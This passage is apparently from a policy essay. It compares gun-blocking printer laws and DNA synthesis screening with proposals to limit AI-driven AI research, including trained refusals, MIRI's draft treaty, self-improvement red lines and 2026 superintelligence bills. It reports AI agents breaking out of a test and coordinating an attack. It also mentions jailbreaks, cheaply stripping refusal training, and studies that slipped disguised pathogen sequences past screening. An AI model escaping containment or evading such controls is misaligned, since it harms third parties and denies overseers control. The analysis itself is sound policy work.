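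Officials can't measure a machine's function as they can its accuracy, so they have to infer it from the design and the seller's claims. According to a bulletin from the California Attorney General (2025), a related law covers machines "marketed or sold as" gun-making equipment, or reasonably designed or intended for that use. In 2023 the legislature also made sellers liable if they knowingly or recklessly lead someone to break the ban. Under the text on FindLaw, advertising that targets people who want to make guns is one of two conditions for presuming that a seller broke this rule. The seller can rebut the presumption.

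The best-known machine of this kind is the Ghost Gunner, a desktop mill from the Texas company Defense Distributed. The company challenged California's law in 2022, but a federal judge refused to suspend the law because he found that the Second Amendment's text does not cover making guns with such a machine. San Diego County later sued over another mill, the Coast Runner, alleging that it was a Ghost Gunner under a new name. If the county is right, a seller can advertise the same machine differently, so a test based only on marketing would fail.

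The US Supreme Court has accepted that an object's function can determine what it is, at least in clear cases. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), it upheld a federal rule on gun-building kits. According to Farrar's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, the Court reasoned that "weapon" can describe "unfinished objects when their intended function is clear".

Few AI tools would have a primary function as clear as a gun-making machine's. An optimiser for training code mainly serves AI development, but hardly any seller would offer one primarily for building banned systems. A ban on tools whose primary function is AI development would cover the optimiser but miss general coding agents, as would a test of design like the nuclear Trigger List's. California covers general-purpose machines by banning the act of making a gun, and an AI law would similarly need to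 ban the use of general tools to build prohibited systems.

### Printers that check the file first

New York and California have gone further and put a duty on the machine's maker. Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* defines blocking technology as hardware or software that stops a job until an algorithm has checked the design file and found that it would not produce a firearm or an illegal part. New York State Senate's *Section 396-EEEE* (2026) bans the sale of printers without this technology. California's act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), uses a similar definition. Neither state was enforcing a blocking duty in late 2026, because both laws first require evidence that the technology can work.

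| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 27 May 2026 | 26 September 2026 |
| Machines covered | 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | 3D printers, except those used only for entertainment props |
| What the machine must block | Firearms, their major components, unfinished gun bodies and machine-gun conversion parts | Firearms and machine-gun conversion parts |
| Who judges feasibility | A working group of experts | The state's Department of Justice, once the standards body ASTM International publishes a standard |
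| If the evidence never comes | No regulations | No duty to keep checking after 1 July 2029 |

New York's working group has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards, and officials then have nine months to write regulations. California's department has two years to issue its rules after it finds a suitable standard, and the sales ban starts a year after that. If ASTM published a standard just before the 2029 cut-off, the ban might not begin until mid-2032. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* notes that the law does not apply to existing printers, and that similar proposals in Colorado and Washington have not yet led to equivalent requirements.

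California's bill was much stronger in June. It would have banned the sale of any printer not on a state list of models whose manufacturers had attested to their blocking technology, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) reports that legislators dropped the mandatory attestations and civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show that they also dropped a proposed crime of disabling a blocker to make guns. The final act puts its duties on printer sellers and relies on existing law to punish people who print guns.

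The technical dispute is about whether software can recognise a gun part from its shape. One method compares each design with a library of known gun files, and another uses software trained to judge what an object is. In ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), an employee of Physna, which develops shape-matching software and has a commercial interest in its use, told the Associated Press that the technique is mature and ready for this job. Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, said of the legislation that "it's not going to work", even though his association supports it. He expects criminals to find ways round the software and warns that stricter screening would block more innocent jobs.

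Decker's second point matters because gun parts are presumably a tiny fraction of what people print, and tubes, brackets and levers can look like them. If 100 of every million print jobs were gun parts, a detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly stopped 1% of everything else would block 95 gun parts and 9,999 lawful objects, or about 105 lawful objects for each gun part. These figures are invented, but any detector would block far more lawful objects than gun parts if the share of lawful jobs it wrongly stopped were much higher than the share of all jobs that are gun parts.

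Screening also requires software to inspect every design, including private and commercially secret ones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls print blocking "simply unfeasible" and says it would harm privacy, free expression and competition. Farrar adds that a state could later extend the system to other objects, such as protest symbols or spare parts that a manufacturer doesn't want others to make.

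As Farrar explains, supporters are betting that most would-be gunmakers will give up if the blocker closes the easy route, so it doesn't need to stop everyone. That bet is reasonable for people who act on impulse or have little skill, but less so for AI, because anyone able to build a banned system would have skilled engineers, a large budget and a strong reason to look for a way around the restriction.

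### DNA synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order have much more experience refusing jobs. A customer sends a sequence, and the company builds the strand chemically. Most orders are for ordinary research, but a customer could also order parts of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin.

In its 2023 guidance, the US Department of Health and Human Services asks suppliers to compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, check who the customer is, and ask for more evidence of a legitimate purpose if they find a match. Suppliers can therefore still sell a vaccine laboratory a sequence that they would refuse to a customer without that evidence. The guidance set the minimum length that screening should detect at 200 DNA letters, falling to 50 in October 2026.

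The guidance is voluntary. To strengthen screening, the White House issued a framework in 2024 that required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened. A May 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version.

Benchtop synthesizers make screening harder because a laboratory that owns one can make its own DNA without placing an order that a supplier could screen. The 2023 guidance recommends that manufacturers vet the buyers of these machines and build in ways to screen sequences, identify users and record what those users make. The check depends on equipment that the user controls, as it does with a 3D printer.

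Two published tests show that screening can fail even when suppliers run it. Edison, Toner and Esvelt, biosecurity researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's knowledge, and that 36 had shipped them. The test is strong evidence that a determined customer could have evaded screening at the time. It is little help in estimating how often screening stops a careless customer, because the researchers set out to defeat it.

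Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025, *Science*) tested four screening tools on more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins. They used AI protein-design programs to change the proteins' sequences while keeping their predicted structure. The tools missed many of the variants. After updates, the tools caught on average 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the remaining 3% would have been harmful.

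Both studies cover a case that suits screening fairly well, because experts broadly agree on which viruses and toxins are dangerous and can list their sequences. Regulators have no such list for AI development.

### An AI model that declines capability work

A developer could train a permitted model to refuse capability work, just as companies already train models to refuse requests for help with weapons. Unlike a printer, a general language model can take into account the surrounding code and the customer's answers about what a job is for. It might help a customer speed up a weather-forecasting program but refuse to speed up the training of a more autonomous agent.

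Narrow tools can't refuse jobs on their own. AlphaChip has no information about whether a chip is for phones or for training AI, so its maker would have to add a separate filter, like the one on a printer. The Gemini models that write AlphaEvolve's edits could refuse a job, although the search program around them could not.

Capability work is also harder to recognise than a gun part. A slow kernel alone doesn't show what the faster version would be used for, and safety researchers need fast kernels too. A strict model would refuse many of these researchers, while a lenient one would help anyone with a plausible story. Developers could check customers, as DNA synthesis companies do, and relax the refusal for laboratories that have shown what they are working on.

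Companies that build their own tools are still a problem. A printer manufacturer and a would-be gunmaker are usually different people, so the manufacturer can restrain the gunmaker. But Anthropic both trains Claude and uses it to build the next Claude, and it could give its own staff a version that does not refuse. A duty to refuse would have to cover models used internally, and someone outside the company would have to check them.

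### The succession problem

Refusals also have to carry over from one model to the next. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this problem in a different setting, namely how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One possibility is a guarantee that American AI systems would refuse to help with such an attack, even if their operators asked. But AI systems already help build their successors, so a model that would never take part in an attack might still help build one that would.

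Their possible solution is for system *n* to refuse to help create system *n* + 1 unless *n* + 1 carries the same guarantee, including this rule about successors. For the three-property rule, each permitted model would refuse to help build a banned system, and would also refuse to help build any model that lacked either refusal.

The problem depends on how much a model refuses. A model that declined all capability work would never knowingly help make a more capable successor, so it would never have to pass its refusal on to one, though people could still build the successor without it. Most proposals would let permitted tools improve other permitted tools, so each new generation could lose the refusal.

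Small failure rates compound over generations. If each model independently had a 95% chance of passing the refusal on intact, the refusal would have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of surviving ten generations. At 99%, the chance would be about 90%. Nobody has measured the real rate, and the failures might not be independent, since a flaw in a shared training method could affect every generation at once.

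Patell and Guest doubt that anyone could make this last. Developers can't yet make even a single model refuse reliably, because users keep finding ways to get answers the developers meant to block. Making refusals persist across many generations would presumably be harder still. People who have a model's weights can also cheaply undo much of its refusal training, so a downloadable model offers little assurance.

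A model can also contribute to a forbidden result indirectly. Patell and Guest point out that AI-assisted research could produce technologies that are dangerous even without the AI that helped invent them, so a full guarantee might require restricting much useful science. A better chip design raises the same problem.

Even a refusal that lasted might be undesirable. Many safety researchers think people must be able to change an AI system's goals to correct mistakes, and Patell and Guest expect a self-perpetuating guarantee to suppress that ability by design. A developer could reduce the danger by training a model to decline to help remove the refusal, but to let people remove it themselves. The chain would then last only as long as every developer wanted to keep it. Patell and Guest also warn that the technology for locking in a good principle could be used to lock in a bad one.

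Patell and Guest see some value in weaker measures. A developer could write the principle into its model specification, the document that describes how a model should behave, and make it hard for staff to remove. That would at least show what the developer intends, even if people could get round it. Special hardware might eventually enforce limits on what AI systems can do, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that developing it could take several years.

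To verify any of these promises, outsiders would have to confirm that the known models refuse as promised and that no secret model exists without the refusal. Patell and Guest consider both extremely difficult, especially when developers want to protect technical secrets. They think ruling out a secret model might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

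## A draft treaty that restricts AI research itself

A developer that trains its own models can give its staff a version that doesn't refuse capability work. A law could instead restrict the work itself, whatever tools people use for it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has proposed rules of this kind. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence.

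The draft treaty caps the computation used in training, puts AI chips under inspection and, in Article VIII, restricts research. It doesn't use the three-property rule, but a legislature could add something like Article VIII to that rule to deal with permitted tools.

### What Article VIII restricts

In the version by Scher and colleagues, restricted research includes:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed to develop such systems
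- methods for training a model across scattered machines outside monitored facilities, or for getting round the caps on computation
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The draft treaty exempts research on a specific application if it doesn't advance "general cognitive capabilities". Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

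Some restricted research could continue. A Research Controls division, part of the coalition's technical body, would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They could not do, fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research, or let anyone in their territory do it.

The draft gives no criterion for telling the two classes apart, so the division would have a lot of power. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also change the boundaries of restricted research immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, approved it.

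An earlier version appeared with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its Article VIII is much broader.

| | Version published with the book | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that raises capabilities or the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use" | Significant gains towards superintelligence, or dramatic savings in computation |
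| Training on scattered machines | All such methods, and any method optimised for consumer hardware | Methods that would enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that evade the caps |
| Approaches other than machine learning | All research | Research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Exemption for specific applications | None | Yes |
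| Name of the stricter class | Banned | Prohibited |

Under the book's wording, an engineer who found a way to train chatbots that cost slightly less to run would be doing restricted research. The November wording would not restrict that work, but the draft doesn't define "significantly" or "dramatically", so someone has to decide what they mean.

### How the article covers tools it doesn't name

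Article VIII defines research by its effect, regardless of who or what does it. Governments have to prevent prohibited research by "any entity" under their jurisdiction. A company would therefore break the rule whether its engineers found a better training algorithm by hand, with a narrow optimiser or with a coding agent left running overnight. Some other proposals would forbid such work only when AI does it.

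The hypothetical company would begin restricted research as soon as it used its optimiser to design a better AI chip or to find an algorithm that greatly reduced the computation needed for a general-purpose model, long before its final training run. The optimiser itself would remain lawful, and a phone maker could use it to design phone chips.

The article also covers a case that a purpose test misses, in which a company repeatedly improves a permitted assistant and ends up with a banned system it never planned. The article restricts research based on what it achieves, so each large improvement to the assistant's training methods would be restricted, whatever the company intended. The drawback is that the article would also restrict improvements to systems that the three-property rule allows, such as a passive oracle.

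The draft also bars governments from assisting prohibited research, including by "providing controlled tools or chips". It doesn't define controlled tools, but the division could presumably publish a control list of them.

The article is weak on software that makes a finished model more capable without retraining it, as AlphaEvolve does for Gemini. Its list mentions only training methods and chips. The team says in its commentary that the ban should also cover algorithms for running models, and the division could add these because the list isn't exhaustive. A legislature that copied the article would do better to name such algorithms.

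### A faster routine for weather models and for training

Suppose a weather service builds a narrow system that looks for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), because its forecasting models do this constantly. The system finds a routine that needs a fifth fewer operations. Training a language model also consists largely of matrix multiplication.

The draft permits building the system. If training it took about as much computation as training AlphaFold, roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, the run would be far below the 10^22 FLOP above which approval is needed. The service can also use the routine in its forecasts, since the exemption covers climate modelling, which is very similar to weather forecasting.

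Publishing the routine is harder to judge. If matrix multiplication makes up 80% of the operations in training a language model, the routine would cut the total by 16%. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given capability threefold each year. At that rate, ordinary progress would save 16% in about two months, so the gain is hardly dramatic and the service could probably publish. The book's version covers any gain in the efficiency of frontier training, so it would probably restrict the routine.

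Even after publication, an AI company could not use the routine freely. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on a whitelist kept by the technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve each run in writing. The draft doesn't make clear whether a piece of basic arithmetic counts as an AI technique. If it does, the company would have to wait until the routine was on the list. The weather service would need the same approval to train a large AI forecasting model, though the technical body can make exceptions for safe uses.

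A whitelist works better for a dual-use routine than a ban on the discovery, because it lets the weather service use the routine while the inspectors keep it out of large training runs. Smaller runs need no approval, so anyone could use the routine in them.

Small savings also add up. Ten unrelated improvements that each cut the operations by 16% would together cut them by more than 80%. The division would have to judge such improvements together, and it could do little about those already published.

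If the routine had instead halved the cost of training, the weather researchers would have done restricted research by accident. The draft and *Article IX* of the book version both require each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing such discoveries. But the researchers would have to recognise what they had found before they posted it online.

### Why the draft also caps training

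The idea of capping training computation by treaty is older than MIRI's draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a moratorium on training above a threshold. MIRI's draft sets three limits:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Other runs above 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run |

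The top limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. Countries would enforce the limits by moving every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a developer with unmonitored chips could carry out small training runs but would struggle to complete a prohibited one.

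If research continued, better algorithms would weaken these limits, as they would Aguirre's cap. At a threefold improvement each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the top of that range, the same hundredfold reduction would take less than 14 months.

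Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. An inspectorate that planned for steady progress would have little time to lower its limits after a jump like that.

Research limits without a cap would also fail, because a company could apply existing methods with many more chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) treats both large training runs and better algorithms as sources of rapid gains.

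Each limit also makes the other easier to enforce. If inspectors find an unfamiliar method in the code for a training run, they have evidence that someone has done restricted research. A researcher who wants to test a new method at scale needs many chips, which the inspectors are monitoring.

### When existing models can do the research

The draft would let people keep running existing models (inference). In August 2025, the team thought these models did not obviously seem able to do research that would bring superintelligence much closer. Peter Barnett's paper *The Closing Window* considers what happens once some models can. Barnett also helped write the draft, so his paper shows how someone on the team thinks its plan could fail.

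Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, but a handful can run it afterwards. Barnett argues that a model able to automate AI research could therefore advance algorithms rapidly through inference alone. Its discoveries would reduce the computation needed to train a successor, perhaps until the training fitted under the cap or onto unmonitored chips. A cap on training does not stop this research. Barnett thinks the model doing the research would very likely be small enough to run on a cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored.

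The work would still be illegal under Article VIII, but it would be much harder to detect. The draft's plan for detecting violations relies mainly on watching people, and Barnett expects restrictions aimed at human researchers to be "far less effective" once AI systems do the research. Governments would also have to monitor inference, even on small clusters. They could look for AI research among the jobs running on the chips or verify that the chips run only approved models.

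Destroying the model would not solve the problem either. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so even a country that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival.

Barnett therefore wants governments to be ready to act before anyone trains such a model. He suggests requiring AI companies to report how far they have automated research, and perhaps placing permanent inspectors inside them. He admits that nobody knows how to measure whether a model is capable enough to set off dangerous AI development by itself.

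This is more urgent now than when the team wrote the draft. METR's study of Anthropic found that AI already helps the company's researchers work considerably faster, though it does not yet automate their work. If the draft took effect today, inspectors who checked only for large training runs would miss most of that help.

### Keeping track of researchers

The draft requires each country to have an agency that explains the limits to researchers and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who work on something close to it. They could also monitor where those people are employed, and place auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI laboratories. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad.

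The plan is feasible only if the number of people to watch is small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. The top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, the main chip companies employ about a million, and millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Two major powers could probably track the leading companies' technical staff, but not everyone with basic knowledge. AI tools may also let people outside those companies do work that once required a leading researcher.

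The team expects intelligence agencies to notice any large secret project. It is less confident that they would notice a few researchers developing a different approach to AI on ordinary computers. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not let inspectors into classified programmes.

A country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must first approve the inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it. The draft partly makes up for the veto by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts, with full access to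 the technical body's information.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version, Scher (2025) called verifying the research ban "one of our big question marks" and described the plan as a "kitchen sink approach" that tries many methods in the hope that they work. That is a fair description. Several of the methods have precedents in arms control, but inspectors there could usually look for missiles or uranium, and an algorithm leaves much less physical evidence.

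### Objections from scientific freedom

The team concedes that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and defends it only as necessary to prevent superintelligence. In the introduction to the book version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the writers also admit that they are not policymakers and do not know international law well.

In the United States, a ban on research could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Scher replies that the government has restricted dangerous knowledge before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if they have never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used the law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before a higher court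 could rule.

Scher also cites the controls on cryptography, which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged in the 1990s. An appeals court sided with Bernstein but later withdrew its decision, so that case didn't settle the question either. Scher accepts that the constitutional position is still unclear.

His other examples were less coercive. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA. In 2014, the US government paused its funding for some research that could make viruses more dangerous but did not ban the research.

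These examples show that limits on research are possible, and Scher claims no more than that. He notes that private companies develop AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons, and that people expect far greater benefits from AI. Cryptography is probably the closest comparison, because encryption methods and training algorithms are both easy to copy. The comparison is discouraging, since the US government gave up most of its controls once encryption software had spread around the world.

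Courts would probably be more willing to uphold a ban on running an experiment than a ban on publishing the result. This is a problem for the suggestion in the draft's commentary that countries start by restricting publication and funding. An American legislature might do better to start by restricting funding and large experiments, although it would then have to allow the publication of some algorithms that help people build banned systems.

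Critics also worry that governments would abuse the power to track researchers and inspect training runs. Scher and colleagues accept the risk but think it is smaller than that of the alternative, in which a private company builds superintelligence controlled by one to ten people. They suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and transparency. Their comparison will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but it gives others little reason to accept the surveillance.

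The draft could also hinder safety research. It lets the technical body make exceptions to the training caps for safety evaluations, but Article VIII has no exemption for safety research. Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make models follow people's wishes, and it also made chatbots far more useful. A similar discovery could count as restricted research under the draft. The team wants the halt to last until researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, so the Research Controls division would have to allow enough of that work for the halt to end.

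## Proposed bans on AI that improves AI

MIRI's draft treaty restricts certain research no matter who does it. Other proposals apply only when an AI system, rather than a human researcher, does the improving. The best-known wording of such a proposal comes from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024.

### The Beijing red line and later versions

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued by the scientists who met as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), proposes a red line against any AI system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", which includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Developers would have to show, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems won't cross the line.

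Taken literally, the rule limits what a system can do as well as what people use it for. A model that could build its own successor unaided would violate the rule even if its developer never let it try, unless safeguards made the attempt impossible.

The rule leaves nearly all permitted tools alone. AlphaChip lays out processors and doesn't improve itself. A narrow optimiser for training code improves a different system, which engineers then train. AlphaEvolve comes closer to improving itself, because it sped up the training of Gemini, whose models write AlphaEvolve's edits. But an engineer sets each problem and decides whether to use the answer, so it still has human approval and assistance. The rule would catch a coding agent that could train an equally able model without help. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI seldom contributed by itself, so the rule probably allows today's agents,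 though that may soon change.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) summarises the red line as a rule against an AI system improving "itself or other AI systems" without approval and assistance. The original red line doesn't mention improving other existing systems. This difference matters because, under the summary, the narrow optimiser falls within the rule and is lawful only because engineers approve and assist its work.

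ControlAI, a London campaign group, proposed a stricter rule later in 2024 in *A Narrow Path*, its plan for preventing superintelligence for 20 years. The rule would forbid using AI systems to improve AI systems. It covers trained software but not programs that people write by hand. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini would break the rule even if an engineer approved it, but a hand-written search program could lawfully find the same faster kernel. AlphaChip would probably be allowed, since it improves a chip and not an AI system, unless the regulator counted hardware.

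The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) took the idea to the United Nations. The French Center for AI Safety and two partner organisations launched it at the start of the General Assembly's high-level week, with more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, presented it to the Security Council. The call asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Its examples include a ban on systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization", but the organisers say they endorse no particular line.

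This example is weaker than the Beijing text. A person would only have to authorise the improvement, not assist with it. The word "significantly" would allow small gains, such as AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time. The example also leaves out the creation of new systems, so a developer could argue that an agent that designs a better successor from scratch has not improved itself.

### What counts as human approval

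A commenter on the announcement of the Global Call asked what a red line on self-improvement would mean in practice. AI companies already use AI to write code, help design hardware and evaluate models. Banning all of these uses would stop much ordinary work. If the ban covered only fully autonomous improvement, a company could employ someone to approve whatever the AI proposes, which "might not actually slow down an intelligence explosion by all that much". Any ban between these two would require a way to measure how autonomous a company's research is.

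Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much human approval limits the speedup from AI. Suppose a research project used to take people 100 hours, and AI agents can now do everything except the approval almost instantly. The project goes 100 times as fast as before if the approver spends one hour on a summary, but only four times as fast if the approver spends 25 hours reading the code and rerunning the main tests. Either would satisfy a law that requires "explicit human approval" without describing the approver's job.

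Requiring a minimum number of hours wouldn't solve the problem, because a company could hire more approvers and have them work in parallel. A tired approver can also spend 25 hours on a change and understand little of it.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which steps need approval. Requiring a person to approve each of AlphaEvolve's intermediate candidates would remove most of the method's value, but a single approval at the start could cover months of work. A workable compromise might be to require approval when a change enters the training of a large model, since engineers already review code at that point.

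The same commenter suggested dropping restrictions on research methods and drawing the line at a dangerous level of ability, measured by tests such as running a small business. This avoids the problem of approval, but much like the three-property rule, it limits the finished system, so it applies only after permitted tools have helped build that system. The organisers wanted a red line on self-improvement for that reason, since they see self-improvement as a precursor to superintelligence.

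### Four safeguards in place of a ban

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear". Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries, and its writers work at American, Chinese and Canadian institutions, among others. They recommend four safeguards for companies that develop the most advanced AI:

- **Understanding.** Staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models and why it believes they are safe, even when AI does most of the work.
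- **Monitoring of computing power.** The company should be able to detect AI agents that seriously misuse its computers, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
- **Disclosure.** It should quickly tell its government about any potentially catastrophic risk that comes from AI-accelerated research.
- **Security.** It should be able to stop outsiders, employees and AI systems from stealing its critical software.

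The first safeguard keeps approval from being a formality by requiring the approver to be able to explain what a change does and why the safety evidence is sound. The approver also must not rely on an AI system's assessment of that evidence without good reason to trust the system. An auditor could test this by interviewing the approver.

Clymer and colleagues want the first two safeguards in place by the time AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". They define this as the point where a company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. If losing half the staff halves output, a company reaches this point once AI doubles each researcher's output, even if people still direct all the work. Kwa estimates that Anthropic has already passed this point, though in the more cautious version of the model it is at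 the borderline.

The other two safeguards should be ready before AI agents can improve rapidly, with little human help, to the point where they could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. "Rapidly" means within about a year, and with less than 100 times the computation that leading developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues aren't sure that AI will ever reach this threshold.

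They call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and none of the safeguards would stop a company from using a permitted tool. Companies have still had trouble with the second safeguard. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a test and coordinated an attack on another company. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

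### Bills and calls for limits in 2026

The attack was one of the reasons that members of Congress gave for proposing bans in September. The table compares two of their bills with public calls by the Future of Life Institute and by a group that includes Bengio. (Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a separate legislative proposal that involves waiting periods.)

| Proposal | What it would stop | Exemption or end point | Penalties | Status |
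|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, permanently; work on large models, temporarily | The pause covers only models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and ends once a new department is staffed and has made safety rules | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of companies | In committee in both chambers after the November elections |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Models that recursively improve themselves, or change their own goals or controls | Ends once federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity | Criminal penalties for staff who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy unauthorised systems | Announced in late September, before introduction |
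| Future of Life Institute's call | Some uses of recursive self-improvement | Ends once research has made it safe | None | Public statement |
| Call by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others | Development of superintelligence | Ends with scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | None | Public statement |

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, says they introduced it on 3 September, but Sanders's office described the bill that day as "forthcoming legislation", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)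 noted that the full text was not yet public.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, also changed their definition between the two dates. On 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity.

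The earlier wording would have banned a general system as good as a person, which is close to Aguirre's full AGI. The later wording would ban only systems above that level. Both apply whether or not a system is autonomous, so a passive oracle that outperformed people in most fields would be illegal, although the three-property rule would permit it.

The bill's effect on tools that help build a banned system is less clear. The Standard reports that it would restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. A broad reading of that would cover AlphaEvolve, coding agents and perhaps any good optimiser. Casar describes the bill more narrowly, saying in the press release that it would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". He also told journalists that it targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.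 A coding agent that works alongside an engineer doesn't develop AI "instead of humans", so most of today's tools would remain lawful under Casar's description.

The pause has a clearer boundary, set at 10^25 operations. While it lasted, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a model above that threshold, or deploy one that was still unreleased. By Aguirre's figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the pause would cover models from as early as 2023. A narrow optimiser that took as much computation as AlphaFold would fall far below the threshold. Companies could therefore keep improving narrow optimisers during the pause, use them to find better training algorithms on small models, and apply those algorithms to large models once the pause ended.

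The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, and would have to cut it by about two-thirds each time to keep up with the threefold annual improvement in algorithms that Scher and colleagues cite.

Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break the law could go to prison, and companies could forfeit intellectual property and other assets, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Other people could be banned from working in the industry for 10 years. The sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty", which would let a court dissolve a company permanently. They compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Such penalties are easier to justify for building superintelligence than for using a coding tool that might have helped someone build it, which is a good reason to define the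 restricted tools precisely.

Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, so Republican control will end when the new Congress meets in January. The current bills will lapse then, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona who helped introduce the House bill, wants its main measures at the top of her party's agenda "on day 1", though President Trump could still veto them.

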